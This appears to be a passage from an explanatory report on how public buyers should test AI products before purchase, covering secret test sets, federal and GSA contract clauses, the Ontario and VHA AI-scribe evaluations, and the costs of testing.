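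An earlier EU judgment, *ATI EAC* (C-331/04), is harder for the county to answer. It allowed a buyer to divide a criterion's points among sub-headings after publishing the tender, but only if knowing the division could not have affected how bidders prepared. A vendor would prepare differently if it had the 500 letters. The county's best reply is that it has published everything that would help a vendor build a better product, such as the categories and the share of handwritten mail. The letters themselves would mainly help a vendor tune its product to the test.

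US federal law makes a similar distinction. By statute, an agency must state every significant evaluation factor and its relative importance, and choose a winner on those factors alone. Federal purchasing regulations have long let agencies leave the rating method out of the tender. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from losing bidders, also lets an agency consider matters that a stated factor logically includes. "Accuracy in sorting scanned benefits mail" would reasonably cover bad handwriting, but an office that took points off a slow product without having mentioned speed would be using an unstated criterion.

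Product tests do lead to protests. Glock challenged, among other things, the US Army's testing of sample pistols before it chose a new service weapon. In *Glock, Inc.* (2017), GAO denied the protest, partly because any errors in the evaluation would not have changed the result. The decision did not depend on hidden test items, so it doesn't settle whether an agency may use them. It does suggest that a vendor has to show that an error could have changed the result.

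Announcing the secrecy also protects the buyer from late protests. Under GAO's rules, a vendor that objects to something evident in the tender documents must protest before the deadline for bids. If the documents say that the letters will stay hidden, a vendor can't wait to see whether it wins before objecting to that. A county buys under its state's law, which may differ, so its lawyers should check both points.

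| Publish with the tender | Keep secret during the test |
|---|---|
| The categories and the scoring guide | The letters |
| How the office draws the letters, and the share of each type in real mail | Which letters it drew |
| The scoring formula, its weight and any minimum threshold | The reference answers |
| Time limits, spending limits and the number of runs | Each product's result on each letter |

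A minimum threshold needs particular care because chance can decide whether a product passes. Suppose the county requires a product to file at least 54 of its 60 reports of a death correctly. A product that gets 92 percent right in the long run would fail about one time in five, while one that gets 85 percent right would pass nearly one time in five. The county also needs a limit on false alarms, because a product could meet this threshold by labelling every letter "report of a death".

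### Federal policy on test data

To guard against overfitting to known test data, OMB, the White House budget office, advised agencies in its March 2024 memo on AI, M-24-10, to make sure that developers did not rely directly on the test data to train their systems. M-24-18, a purchasing memo issued later that year, covered contract terms, including agencies' rights to test and monitor what they bought.

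The next administration replaced both memos in April 2025. M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, left out its purchasing advice, including the passage on overfitting, but still requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. An agency that can't inspect the system itself may send it queries and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get results back. The second option is much weaker because the vendor runs the test.

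Like M-24-18, which it replaced, M-25-22 calls for independent evaluations on data the vendor can't see, which is the practical remedy for overfitting. It also requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

OMB's December 2025 memo, M-26-04, carries out an executive order that requires the language models agencies buy to follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies are to collect documents from vendors, such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works. The memo left M-25-22's rules on test data in place but gave agencies a new and much vaguer quality to test for.

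### The General Services Administration's clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts that other federal agencies buy through, proposed a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, that would have given the government a strong right to run secret tests. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government assess a system "as deployed and configured for government users, at any time using its own benchmarks". The vendor would have had to supply tools for automated testing of the live product, while the government would have been "under no obligation to disclose" its data or methods.

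The draft also classed the government's benchmarks and test data as "Government Data", so they fell under its ban on "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" AI models with such data. Without a provision like this, a vendor might argue that test letters are not the customer's records and that it may keep them.

GSA published a revised draft in June after industry objected. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the government kept its right to unannounced tests and the ban on training. The government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a vendor.

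The final version appeared at the end of September and took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets contracting officers use it while formal rulemaking continues. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final text, under which the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" (large language model). The government can test for bias, safety, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.

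| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | Where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Where the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature |
| Vendor's duty on "unbiased AI" | Commercial efforts to comply | Full compliance | Reasonable efforts to give factual, objective answers |
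| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | "At any time" |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set for each contract | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

Will reports that the final clause gives cloud hosts, technical support and similar providers access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, quotes the rule that when a contract ends, the vendor must delete government data and custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and document the deletion. Embeddings are numerical versions of a text that a product uses for searching, so a vendor that deleted only the original scans could still have the letters in that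 form.

Some of the rights are weaker than they first appear. As Zava points out, the vendor now has to make only "best efforts" to provide testing tools. Before replacing a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the old and new ones side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one. If a change makes answers less accurate, the vendor must report it within seven days of identifying it, which may be after the change has reached users.

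A vendor that builds on another company's model can't promise much more. In September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models. If the county's vendor used that model, it could not keep the product unchanged past the end of November. The final clause therefore requires such a vendor to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and to offer access to the successor model when it can. Thirty days is plenty for the county to rerun 500 letters and mark the categories by computer, but it may be tight if staff also have to mark 500 draft replies.

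The county can borrow GSA's wording, but that clause mostly applies after the government has chosen a vendor. Losing bidders never sign the contract, even though their products process the same 500 letters. Every bidder should therefore sign a short test agreement before receiving any letters. The agreement should ban training on the letters and set a date for deleting them, whether the bidder wins or loses.

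### Whether secret tests make termination arbitrary

Vendors' main objection is that an agency could end a contract because of a test they have never seen. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) makes this objection to GSA on behalf of small and medium-sized software firms. Without even a general description of the tests, a vendor can't tell whether its product would pass. Two agencies might also interpret the same principle differently, and the tests could change with a new administration or after a quarrel with an official. ACT cites the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that this danger is real. It predicts that vendors will raise prices to cover the risk and that some small firms will not bid.

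The June draft did give vendors some protection. The government had to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). ACT complained that the draft set no minimum time for the repair, so an agency could give notice and terminate soon afterwards. A vendor that could see the tests only at that stage would find them more useful in a lawsuit than for fixing its product.

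ACT accepts that companies might build models to pass specific tests if those tests weren't hidden. It asks for a general description of the benchmarks, fixed when the parties sign, and a reasonable time to correct failures. A buyer can agree to both without revealing any test items.

Most of the arbitrariness comes from how vaguely the government defines what it is testing for. A vendor that knows the county's six categories and its scoring guide can collect similar letters and estimate its own score. It can't do the same for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says she wants agencies to test for bias but doesn't know exactly what the phrase means. Even if the government published every question in such a test, a vendor would still have to guess how officials would judge the answers.

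The final clause only partly meets the objection. It removed most of the language on "unbiased AI" and capped the costs a vendor might owe. But it also widened the right to suspend a product, so that suspension no longer requires an unresolved performance problem. A long suspension could hurt a small vendor nearly as much as termination.

Secrecy leaves a buyer some room for abuse even when the criterion is clear. An office that regrets its choice of vendor could pick unusually hard letters for the next test, and the vendor would struggle to prove it. The contract should therefore specify how the office selects the letters as well as the score the product must reach.

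The contract should also allow for bad luck. Suppose the county may act whenever accuracy falls below 80 percent on a monthly sample of 200 letters. A product whose true accuracy stays at 85 percent has about a 2 percent chance of falling below that line in any one month, and about a two in three chance of doing so at least once over a four-year contract. If the county can act only after two bad months in a row, the chance of a false alarm over the four years falls to about 2 percent. A product whose accuracy had dropped to 75 percent would still have a nearly 90 percent chance of failing in both of the first two months.

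After two bad months, the office could give notice, allow 30 days for repairs, and then test the product on fresh letters. It should run the free model it has kept unchanged on the same letters, in case the mail has become harder. Fixing the description for four years, as ACT wants, would be too rigid if the county adds a category or redesigns a form. The contract can let the office change the description with notice, as long as earlier failures don't count under the new rules.

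Some vendors object to any responsibility for a model they didn't build. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, as calling it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything such a model does. The objection is fair when applied to large damages, but weaker when applied to the county's right to end the contract. The vendor chose the model and sold the product as a whole, and the county shouldn't have to keep paying for a product that no longer sorts its mail.

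### Licences that forbid testing

A buyer can also lose the right to test by accepting a vendor's standard terms. Stanford's law school nearly accepted a licence, described by Ho and colleagues, that banned any "test or review". If nobody had read it closely, the school could have paid for the product and then broken the contract by checking whether it worked.

Lawyers use the name "DeWitt clause" for a contract term that forbids customers from publishing benchmark results. In the 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly, and Oracle then began to use such terms. In 2003 a New York court restrained the security-software company Network Associates from using a clause that barred customers from publishing test results or reviews without its consent. The ruling rested partly on misleading wording that made the ban look like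 an official rule, so buyers can't assume that every such clause is invalid.

A ban on publishing does less direct harm than a ban on testing, because the county could still choose the best product for itself. But the county could not share its results with a neighbouring county, and it might have to choose between honouring the contract and answering a public-records request. The vendor could reasonably worry that readers will judge the whole product by a result from one office's mail. The contract can address this by requiring the county to publish its method, the date and the product version with any score.

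Terms that don't mention testing can have the same effect. A ban on automated queries might stop the office from sending 500 letters at once, and a ban on trying to identify a product's components might rule out checks for model substitution. The risk may be greatest during the tender, when a clerk opens a trial account and accepts its terms.

GSA's final clause deals with this by taking precedence over conflicting terms of service, including terms that a user accepts with a click, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The county needs the same provision in its contract and in the test agreement that bidders sign beforehand.

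### When a vendor disputes the result

A losing vendor may suspect that the office changed the letters or the answers after seeing the scores. The office can rule this out with a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long with the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file.

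The simplest method is to publish one fingerprint of the whole test file before opening the bids. But the office would then have to show a vendor the entire file to prove anything about a single letter. It can avoid this by giving each item its own fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, y_i), \qquad c = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_{500})$$

$H$ is the hash function, $x_i$ is a letter, $y_i$ its reference answer, $r_i$ a long random code, and the double bar means joining the pieces end to end. The office publishes only $c$. If a vendor challenges letter 217, the office gives it that letter, its answer, its code and the list of 500 fingerprints. The vendor can then recalculate $h_{217}$ and $c$ to confirm that the office changed nothing, while the other answers stay hidden. Without the random codes, a vendor that already has the letters could work out each answer by trying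 all six categories until the fingerprint matched. The office should seal the scoring guide and formula in the same way, or publish them.

A fingerprint proves that the test hasn't changed, but not that it was fair to begin with. To show that it didn't pick the letters to suit a favoured vendor, the office can publish a fingerprint of the numbered list of the year's letters and name a future state lottery draw. The computer then uses the winning numbers as the starting point for its random selection. Anyone who has the list can repeat the selection and check that it gives the same letters.

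Some of the sealed answers will be wrong, so the office should announce in the tender which letters it will recheck and how it will correct the answers. The clerks who recheck the letters should not know which product gave which answer. Any correction must apply to every product, and the office should keep the sealed original next to the new answer, with a reason for the change.

Corrections matter most when scores are close. Suppose product A beats product B by five letters out of 500, ignoring the weights for different types. If the office corrects a letter's answer from the one A gave to the one B gave, A loses a mark and B gains one, so the gap shrinks by two. Three such corrections would put B ahead. The office can save time by first checking the letters that only one product got right, because correcting any other letter changes the gap by at most one.

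An independent reviewer, such as an auditor from another county or a university statistician, can settle disputes that the fingerprint can't. The tender should name the reviewer so that vendors can object before the test. The reviewer sees the letters, the sealed answers and the outputs with the vendors' names removed. The reviewer can order the office to correct a mark for every vendor or repeat a run that went wrong, but the office still chooses the product.

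Federal bid protests offer a model for keeping the test secret during a dispute. GAO can let a protester's outside lawyers and experts see confidential documents under a protective order, which forbids them to share the contents with their client. Under such an order, they could mount a serious challenge to the marking without giving the vendor the test.

Once the purchase is over, the office can usually be much more open. It shouldn't reuse letters that have passed through vendors' services, so it loses little by showing bidders the answers. Privacy is the main obstacle, because even a letter with invented names may describe a recognisable family. The office could let bidders inspect the letters in a supervised room and release copies only of those it has checked again. If it ran everything on its own machines and wants to keep the set, it could show bidders 50 randomly chosen letters and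 retire those.

### Checklist of clauses

The figures are examples for the county and would need adjusting for other purchases.

| Document | Subject | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Notice of the test | Every product will sort 500 unseen letters, and the letters and answers will stay secret until the award |
| Tender | Scoring | The exact formula, 40 of 100 points for accuracy, at least 54 of 60 reports of a death filed correctly, and a limit on false alarms |
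| Tender | Equal treatment | The same 24 practice letters and limits for everyone, with answers to any bidder's question sent to all |
| Tender | Sealing and corrections | The date for publishing the fingerprint, and the rule for rechecking answers |
| Tender | Disputes | The reviewer's name and powers, and a deadline for challenges |
| Test agreement | Permission | The office may test the product by automated means and record the results, whatever the vendor's standard terms say |
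| Test agreement | Use of the letters | No training, no labelling by the vendor's staff, and deletion within 30 days by the vendor and its suppliers, whether or not it wins |
| Contract | Later tests | The office may test the live product at any time on letters of its choice, drawn by the published method |
| Contract | New models | Access to the old and new versions side by side for 30 days, copies of the developer's notices, and a right to leave if the new version fails |
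| Contract | Poor results | Action only after two bad months, then 30 days for repairs, a fresh test and a right to leave without penalty |
| Contract | Sharing results | The office may publish scores with the method, date and product version |
| Contract | End of the contract | Written proof of deletion that covers copies, search indexes and any model trained on the county's letters |

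## What happened when public purchasers tested vendors

Two public purchasers went ahead with AI note-taking software even though it produced poor notes in tests. Ontario's purchasing agency tested products on two recordings and approved 20 vendors, all of which had submitted notes with mistakes. The US Veterans Health Administration tested 11 products on five recorded visits, and clinicians wrote better notes than the products in all five cases. Five months after those results appeared, a contract for the same kind of software was reported, with a ceiling of $775.72 million.

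These products, known as AI scribes, record a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the medical note. The clinician is supposed to check the draft before it goes into the patient's record.

### Ontario's two recordings

Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists to choose from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency tested the bidders' products. Each bidder received the same two simulated recordings, ran its product on them without the agency watching, and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

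Nine of the 20 approved vendors returned notes with invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found" where the conversation had not covered masses. Notes from 12 vendors named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen vendors left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

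Two recordings reveal little about any product's error rate, and the 20 results aren't independent because every product processed the same conversations. If one drug name was hard to make out, that alone could account for most of the 12 errors. So the test doesn't show that 60 percent of scribes regularly record the wrong drug.

The bad notes are still hard to excuse because, as the auditor points out, vendors working offline could have rerun the recordings or altered the notes before sending them.

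The auditor's counts cover only approved vendors. They don't show how many bidders the agency turned down, or whether those bidders wrote worse notes.

### How a product could fail on accuracy and still pass

In the first of two stages, bidders certified that their own products met certain requirements, including the ability to produce comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators gave them up to 530 points. The table combines some of the auditor's smaller categories.

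| Criterion | Points available | Average for the 20 approved vendors | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 | 68% |
| Security | 93 | 55 | 59% |
| Accepting the agency's standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Business, including price and training | 28 | 23 | 82% |
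| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

A bidder needed 371 of the 530 points, or 70 percent, to pass, and no criterion had its own minimum. Accuracy was worth 20 points, so a product whose notes earned none of them could still pass with about 73 percent of the other 510. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, including 12 for accuracy. Without those 12, it would still have scored 393, which is 22 above the pass mark.

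The auditor adds that a bidder could have scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls all at once. That would have been much harder, because those three are worth 123 points and the bidder would have needed 371 of the remaining 407, or 91 percent.

Being local mattered far more to a vendor's score than writing good notes. A vendor with no presence in Ontario lost 159 points, which left exactly the 371 required to pass, so it needed full marks on everything else, including accuracy. A firm with its headquarters in the province could have submitted two useless notes, lost another 139 points elsewhere, and still passed.

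The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, and setting minimum scores for them. For this purchase, a minimum would have mattered much more than a heavier weight. Supply Ontario approved every vendor whose total score was high enough, so vendors could make up for bad notes by scoring well on other criteria. If accuracy had carried 20 percent of the points instead of 4, with the other criteria scaled down to match, the average approved vendor's total would have fallen from 405 to about 390. At 40 percent, it would have been about 372, still just enough to pass.

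The agency required bidders to score 70 percent overall. If it had required 70 percent on accuracy alone, bidders would have needed 14 points out of 20, but the average approved vendor got 12.

A minimum would also have required a larger test. Rejecting every product that named the wrong drug would have left the agency with eight vendors, but the test used only two recordings, so chance could have decided some of those results.

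### What Ontario agreed to change

Supply Ontario refused one recommendation outright and accepted others in weaker form than the auditor had proposed.

| The auditor's recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy | Refused. It considers the weights appropriate once the mandatory criteria are counted too |
| Set minimum scores for them | Accepted for future AI purchases, to emphasise "security and privacy controls" |
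| Make scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note | Will work with vendors to find out whether this is feasible |
| Get evidence of bias testing, or do the testing itself | Will require results from vendors |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed, but will "consider" using them |
| Get independent security reports every year | Accepted, and already in all current scribe contracts |

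The refusal is hard to defend on accuracy. The mandatory criteria belonged to the first stage, in which vendors vouched for themselves, so they added no evidence about the notes. The promise of minimum scores is an improvement, but it mentions only security and privacy, so Supply Ontario could keep it and still approve a product that scored zero for accuracy.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for public purchasing, defended the programme on the day the report came out. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports him as saying that doctors make the final decisions about treatment and that the made-up content had appeared in testing, not in real use. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* also quotes him as saying that doctors who use scribes save an average of five to seven hours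 a week.

The second part of that defence doesn't answer the auditor's criticism. A purchaser tests products to find faults before doctors encounter them, but Supply Ontario found the faults and approved the vendors anyway. Doctors were also already using scribes, as the figure for hours saved implies. The auditor, Shelley Spence, told reporters that her own doctor had used one during a recent appointment.

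The argument that doctors check the notes is stronger, because OntarioMD's guidelines had told them to. But the approved products did not have to ask doctors to confirm that they had checked them, and the province's test did not measure how many mistakes a doctor would catch.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' claims about themselves matters more than the invented content. Eleven of the 20 vendors, for example, supplied no independent security audit, and the agency accepted vendors' assurances that they kept data in Canada. Raza and Spithoff want Supply Ontario or a third party to verify such claims before the agency buys a patient-record system for the whole province.

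Verification would help with security and privacy, but it would not have been enough to ensure accuracy. Medical professionals checked only one part of the bid, the notes, against the original material. They found the mistakes, but the scoring formula gave them almost no weight.

### A warning in a vendor's own report

The same audit covers a second Ontario purchase, the Document Verification Service, for which the government relied on tests the vendor supplied. The service is meant to let people prove their identity online by comparing their face with a document. Such systems can work less well for some groups than for others, so the province's rules call for testing on a representative range of users.

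The vendor's 2022 report covered 214 people, a group the report itself called "too small" and not diverse enough. A 2023 test of the system's defences against fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The auditor found that the ministry had not challenged either report and, as of November 2025, had no plan for more representative tests.

The ministry has since told the auditor that it is introducing the service in phases and testing it on a range of users, and that people can prove their identity in person instead. The auditor has not yet checked this. The vendor had disclosed the weakness, but someone at the ministry still had to read the report and decide that 214 people were not enough.

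### The veterans' five visits

The VHA's test was larger than Ontario's and included notes written by clinicians. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises the study, which Ashok Reddy and colleagues published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on April 17, 2026. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from audio recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters then marked the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

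Trained actors played the patients, according to the magazine Federal Practitioner. The visits covered acute back pain, chest pain, a new diagnosis of diabetes, a consultation with a pharmacist, and a nurse's follow-up of a patient with heart failure. Two recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and one had speakers wearing medical masks. According to NEJM Clinician, three clinicians and all 11 scribes produced notes for each visit, and six raters scored each note.

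The raters used a standard scale for medical notes with ten headings, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and freedom from invented content. The maximum score was 50. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives average scores for three of the visits.

| Visit | Clinicians' notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
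| Second visit | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Third visit | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

The clinicians did at least as well on the noisy recording as on the other two, so the noise evidently didn't stop people from following the conversation. The scribes lost more than half the available points on that recording. The gap between clinicians and scribes was also unusually wide for the visit with masks. But each of these conditions appeared in only one visit, so the study can't separate the effect of noise from anything else that made the back-pain visit hard for software. Playing the scribes the same conversation with and without noise would have isolated its effect.

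The clinicians' notes gave the VHA a human baseline, like the one the county gets by scoring its own clerks. The notes scored 38.4 on the third visit, which suggests that even people found it difficult. Ontario had no such baseline, so we don't know how many details a doctor would have missed working from the same two recordings.

The comparison with people is imperfect. The clinicians wrote their notes from recordings, outside their normal working conditions. None of them was a professional scribe, and a scribe might have done better. Raters may also have guessed from the style which notes came from software.

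The published results don't name any vendors, which is their largest gap. Reddy and colleagues say "contractual limitations" prevent them from interpreting the results for particular products. Purchasers see only an average across 11 scribes, which could hide large differences. On the third visit, the scribes' average of 32.8 could have come from one scribe matching the clinicians' 38.4 and the other ten averaging 32.2. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led an earlier study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that quality is "quite variable across vendors".

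### Whether the scores shaped the purchase

The recordings were part of AI Tech Sprint, a contest that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the VHA's parent department, launched in 2023. Microsoft (2024) says that more than 150 companies entered and that three rounds reduced them to five. The VA told entrants that winners might receive contracts for pilot projects without further competition, according to its *Special Notice*, posted in May 2025. Vendors were therefore competing for a real prize, unlike in a research study that a purchaser is free to ignore.

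Who won, and why, is less clear. The notice lists two winners, Abridge and Carahsoft. Carahsoft resells other companies' software to government. Microsoft says its own scribe, DAX Copilot, was the winning product. Knowtex (2025), a smaller vendor, describes itself as one of the top three winners. With no published scores, other hospitals can't tell which of these products wrote the best notes.

Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* reports that in July 2024 the VA intended to give pilot contracts to Abridge and to Nuance, which Microsoft owns. Nuance never received one, and Knowtex took its place. Abridge's contract was reportedly worth $5.3 million, and Knowtex says its own is worth $15 million. The companies had to meet further requirements before they could connect to the VA's systems, so good notes were at most one of several conditions.

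The notice calls the contest "rigorous and competitive" but doesn't specify how much the quality of the notes counted. The VA may have picked the products that wrote the best notes, or products that wrote average notes but fitted its record systems well.

The VA then ran pilots in working clinics. GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities* quotes Worthington, a VA official, telling a hearing that structured pilots "help us decide what to purchase". Citing the vendor's announcement, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Abridge's product was running in more than 75 VA medical centres by September 2026. The product worked with both of the VA's patient-record systems, which a test on five recordings could not have shown.

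The study was published too late to influence bids for the larger contract. The Department of Veterans Affairs' notice inviting bids, *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2026), set a deadline of April 6, and the *Annals* published the study 11 days later. The VA probably had the results long before then, because Microsoft announced its win in June 2024. If the 11 products date from the contest, the published scores describe software that was nearly two years old, and current versions may do better.

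The new contract can include several vendors, and each medical centre or regional network can place its own orders. Govly's *VA Solicitation for Enterprise Ambient Scribe AI SaaS Solutions* (2026) puts the maximum at 4.7 million user-months over five years. A hospital manager choosing between the approved products would benefit from a score for each one, but the published study reports only the average. Ontario's doctors have much the same problem, because the audit counts the faults without naming the products responsible.

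### Live demonstrations in a national programme

A later Canadian programme did use live demonstrations. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting of health officials and companies, describes how Canada Health Infoway offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free AI scribe for a year. A national advisory group set the clinical, privacy and security requirements, helped test the vendors and watched their demonstrations. The programme drew on Ontario's earlier work and saved each province from repeating the evaluation. Most regions let clinicians pick any approved vendor, while Nova Scotia chose one for everybody.

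More than 10,000 clinicians signed up within two weeks. In an independent evaluation, about 90 percent rated their scribe valuable and about three-quarters said it saved time. These are good reasons to buy scribes, but they don't measure the accuracy of the notes. The summary gives no error counts from the vendor tests, so we can't compare the products that passed with Ontario's 20.

### The tests side by side

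| Test | Who held the material | What vendors saw | Number of cases | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's scribes | Supply Ontario | Both recordings, which they processed out of its sight | 2 recordings | 20 of 530 points, with no minimum |
| Ontario's identity check | The vendor | Everything, since the vendor supplied the tests | 214 people in the 2022 test | The ministry did not challenge the reports |
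| VHA's scribes | The VHA | Their products processed the recordings | 5 recorded visits | Not published |
| Canada's national programme | Not published | Not published, though vendors also gave live demonstrations | Not published | Not published |

Purchasers choose separately how many cases to test and how much weight to give the result. If Ontario had used 200 recordings but kept the same formula, a product that wrote worthless notes could still have passed. The VHA's design was better, but outsiders can't tell whether the VA used it well.

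### Why the faults changed so little

This happened partly because Supply Ontario was compiling a list, and a long list looks like a success because it gives doctors more choice. An agency that has to pick one product must at least compare it with the others, but an agency that approves 20 doesn't have to decide whether the nineteenth is good enough unless the rules set a minimum standard.

Even an organisation that picks one product may overrule its own test, as McLeod Health did when it passed over the scribe with the best notes. But McLeod knew it was giving up better notes, whereas Ontario used a formula that applied the trade-off automatically to every vendor before anyone had read a note.

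Purchasers also expected clinicians to correct the mistakes. This is reasonable for some errors, since a doctor who has just prescribed a drug has a good chance of noticing if the note names a different one. But Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are the most common type of error and harder to spot than inventions, because the rest of the note still reads well. In Ontario's test, 17 vendors left out mental-health details and 12 got the drug wrong, so review may work worst on the fault that affected the most products.

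Nobody has measured how well this safeguard works. Anderson said there was no research on the notes that enter the record after a clinician has edited them. Her own study found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day and catches nine out of ten such errors would still leave six in patients' records every day. That catch rate is invented, but a purchaser that relies on human review should find out the real one, which it could do by giving doctors drafts with known mistakes and counting how many remain after editing.

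The strongest argument for buying scribes despite their faults is that doctors who spend their evenings on paperwork make mistakes too. Most participants in the C.D. Howe meeting thought that investing too little in health AI was riskier than wider use, provided that safeguards kept pace. A purchaser can still buy a product that tests poorly and limit where staff use it, for example by keeping it out of noisy rooms until the vendor has fixed the problem. Ontario's audit describes no such limits on the 20 approved products.

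The county benefits office could also fall back on human review, but it would lose most of what it is paying for, because clerks who read every letter to check its category could sort the letters themselves. Before the test, the office should decide which mistakes clerks will look for, estimate how long that will take, and add the cost of that time to each product's price.

Ontario's evaluators wrote down what was wrong with each vendor's notes, and the auditor later used those comments to show problems that weren't visible in the total scores. If the agency had kept only the totals, the public would have seen 20 vendors with an average of 405 points against a pass mark of 371. The C.D. Howe Institute notes that the auditor's office follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five, so Supply Ontario will have to account for its promises in 2028.

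## What testing costs and how small buyers can share it

Testing three products on 500 letters would cost the county benefits office about $15,000, nearly all of it in staff time. That is less than 1 percent of a $2 million contract but three-quarters of a $20,000 one. For a small purchase, the office needs to either run a much smaller test or share the cost with other buyers.

### The benefits office's bill

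The table covers 500 letters for the comparison, 200 in reserve and 24 for practice. Hourly costs, including benefits, are $40 for a clerk, $80 for an analyst and $150 for a lawyer. These costs and the times are assumptions that a county would replace with its own figures.

| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test plan and scoring guide | 24 analyst hours | $1,920 |
| Draw the letters and find the rare types | 16 analyst hours | $1,280 |
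| Replace personal details, at 6 minutes a letter | 72 clerk hours | $2,880 |
| Check privacy law and write the test agreement | 20 lawyer hours | $3,000 |
| Label each letter twice, at 2 minutes a time, and settle disagreements | 56 clerk hours | $2,240 |
| Set up and run three products | 24 analyst hours | $1,920 |
| Pay for usage: 3,200 letters at 5 cents | | $160 |
| Recheck doubtful answers and analyse the results | 12 clerk hours, 16 analyst hours | $1,760 |
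| Total | 240 hours | $15,160 |

Usage is the smallest cost, even though every product sorts the 500 letters twice and the winner also sorts the reserve. Privacy and legal work combined cost more than twice as much as the reference answers.

Halving the number of letters would save only about $2,600, because each letter costs about $7 to anonymise and label. It would also raise the smallest gap the office could reliably detect between two products from about 5 points to about 7.

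Costs rise quickly when people have to mark the outputs. If the products also drafted replies, staff would have 1,500 drafts to read, which at five minutes each would add $5,000. Legal tests cost even more. Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark*, point out that these tests usually need trained people to mark the answers, so the cost rises with every product tested. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 test of legal research products, four products and a group of lawyers each answered 200 questions, and at least two people marked each answer, which makes about 2,000 markings. At ten minutes each and $150 an hour, the marking would cost $50,000, not including the cost of writing the questions.

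Upkeep costs extra. If a clerk sorts 50 live letters a week and an analyst spends two hours a month on the results, the county will pay about $5,400 a year, or $21,500 over a four-year contract. That is more than the original test cost, but the office would need to monitor the product even if it hadn't tested it before buying, so this shouldn't count as a cost of the original test.

### When a test pays for itself

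A test before purchase is worth its cost if

$$p \times G > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the test changes the office's choice, $G$ is the average gain when it does, and $C$ is the cost of the test. Luck will sometimes lead the office to a worse product, so $G$ has to be an average that includes those cases.

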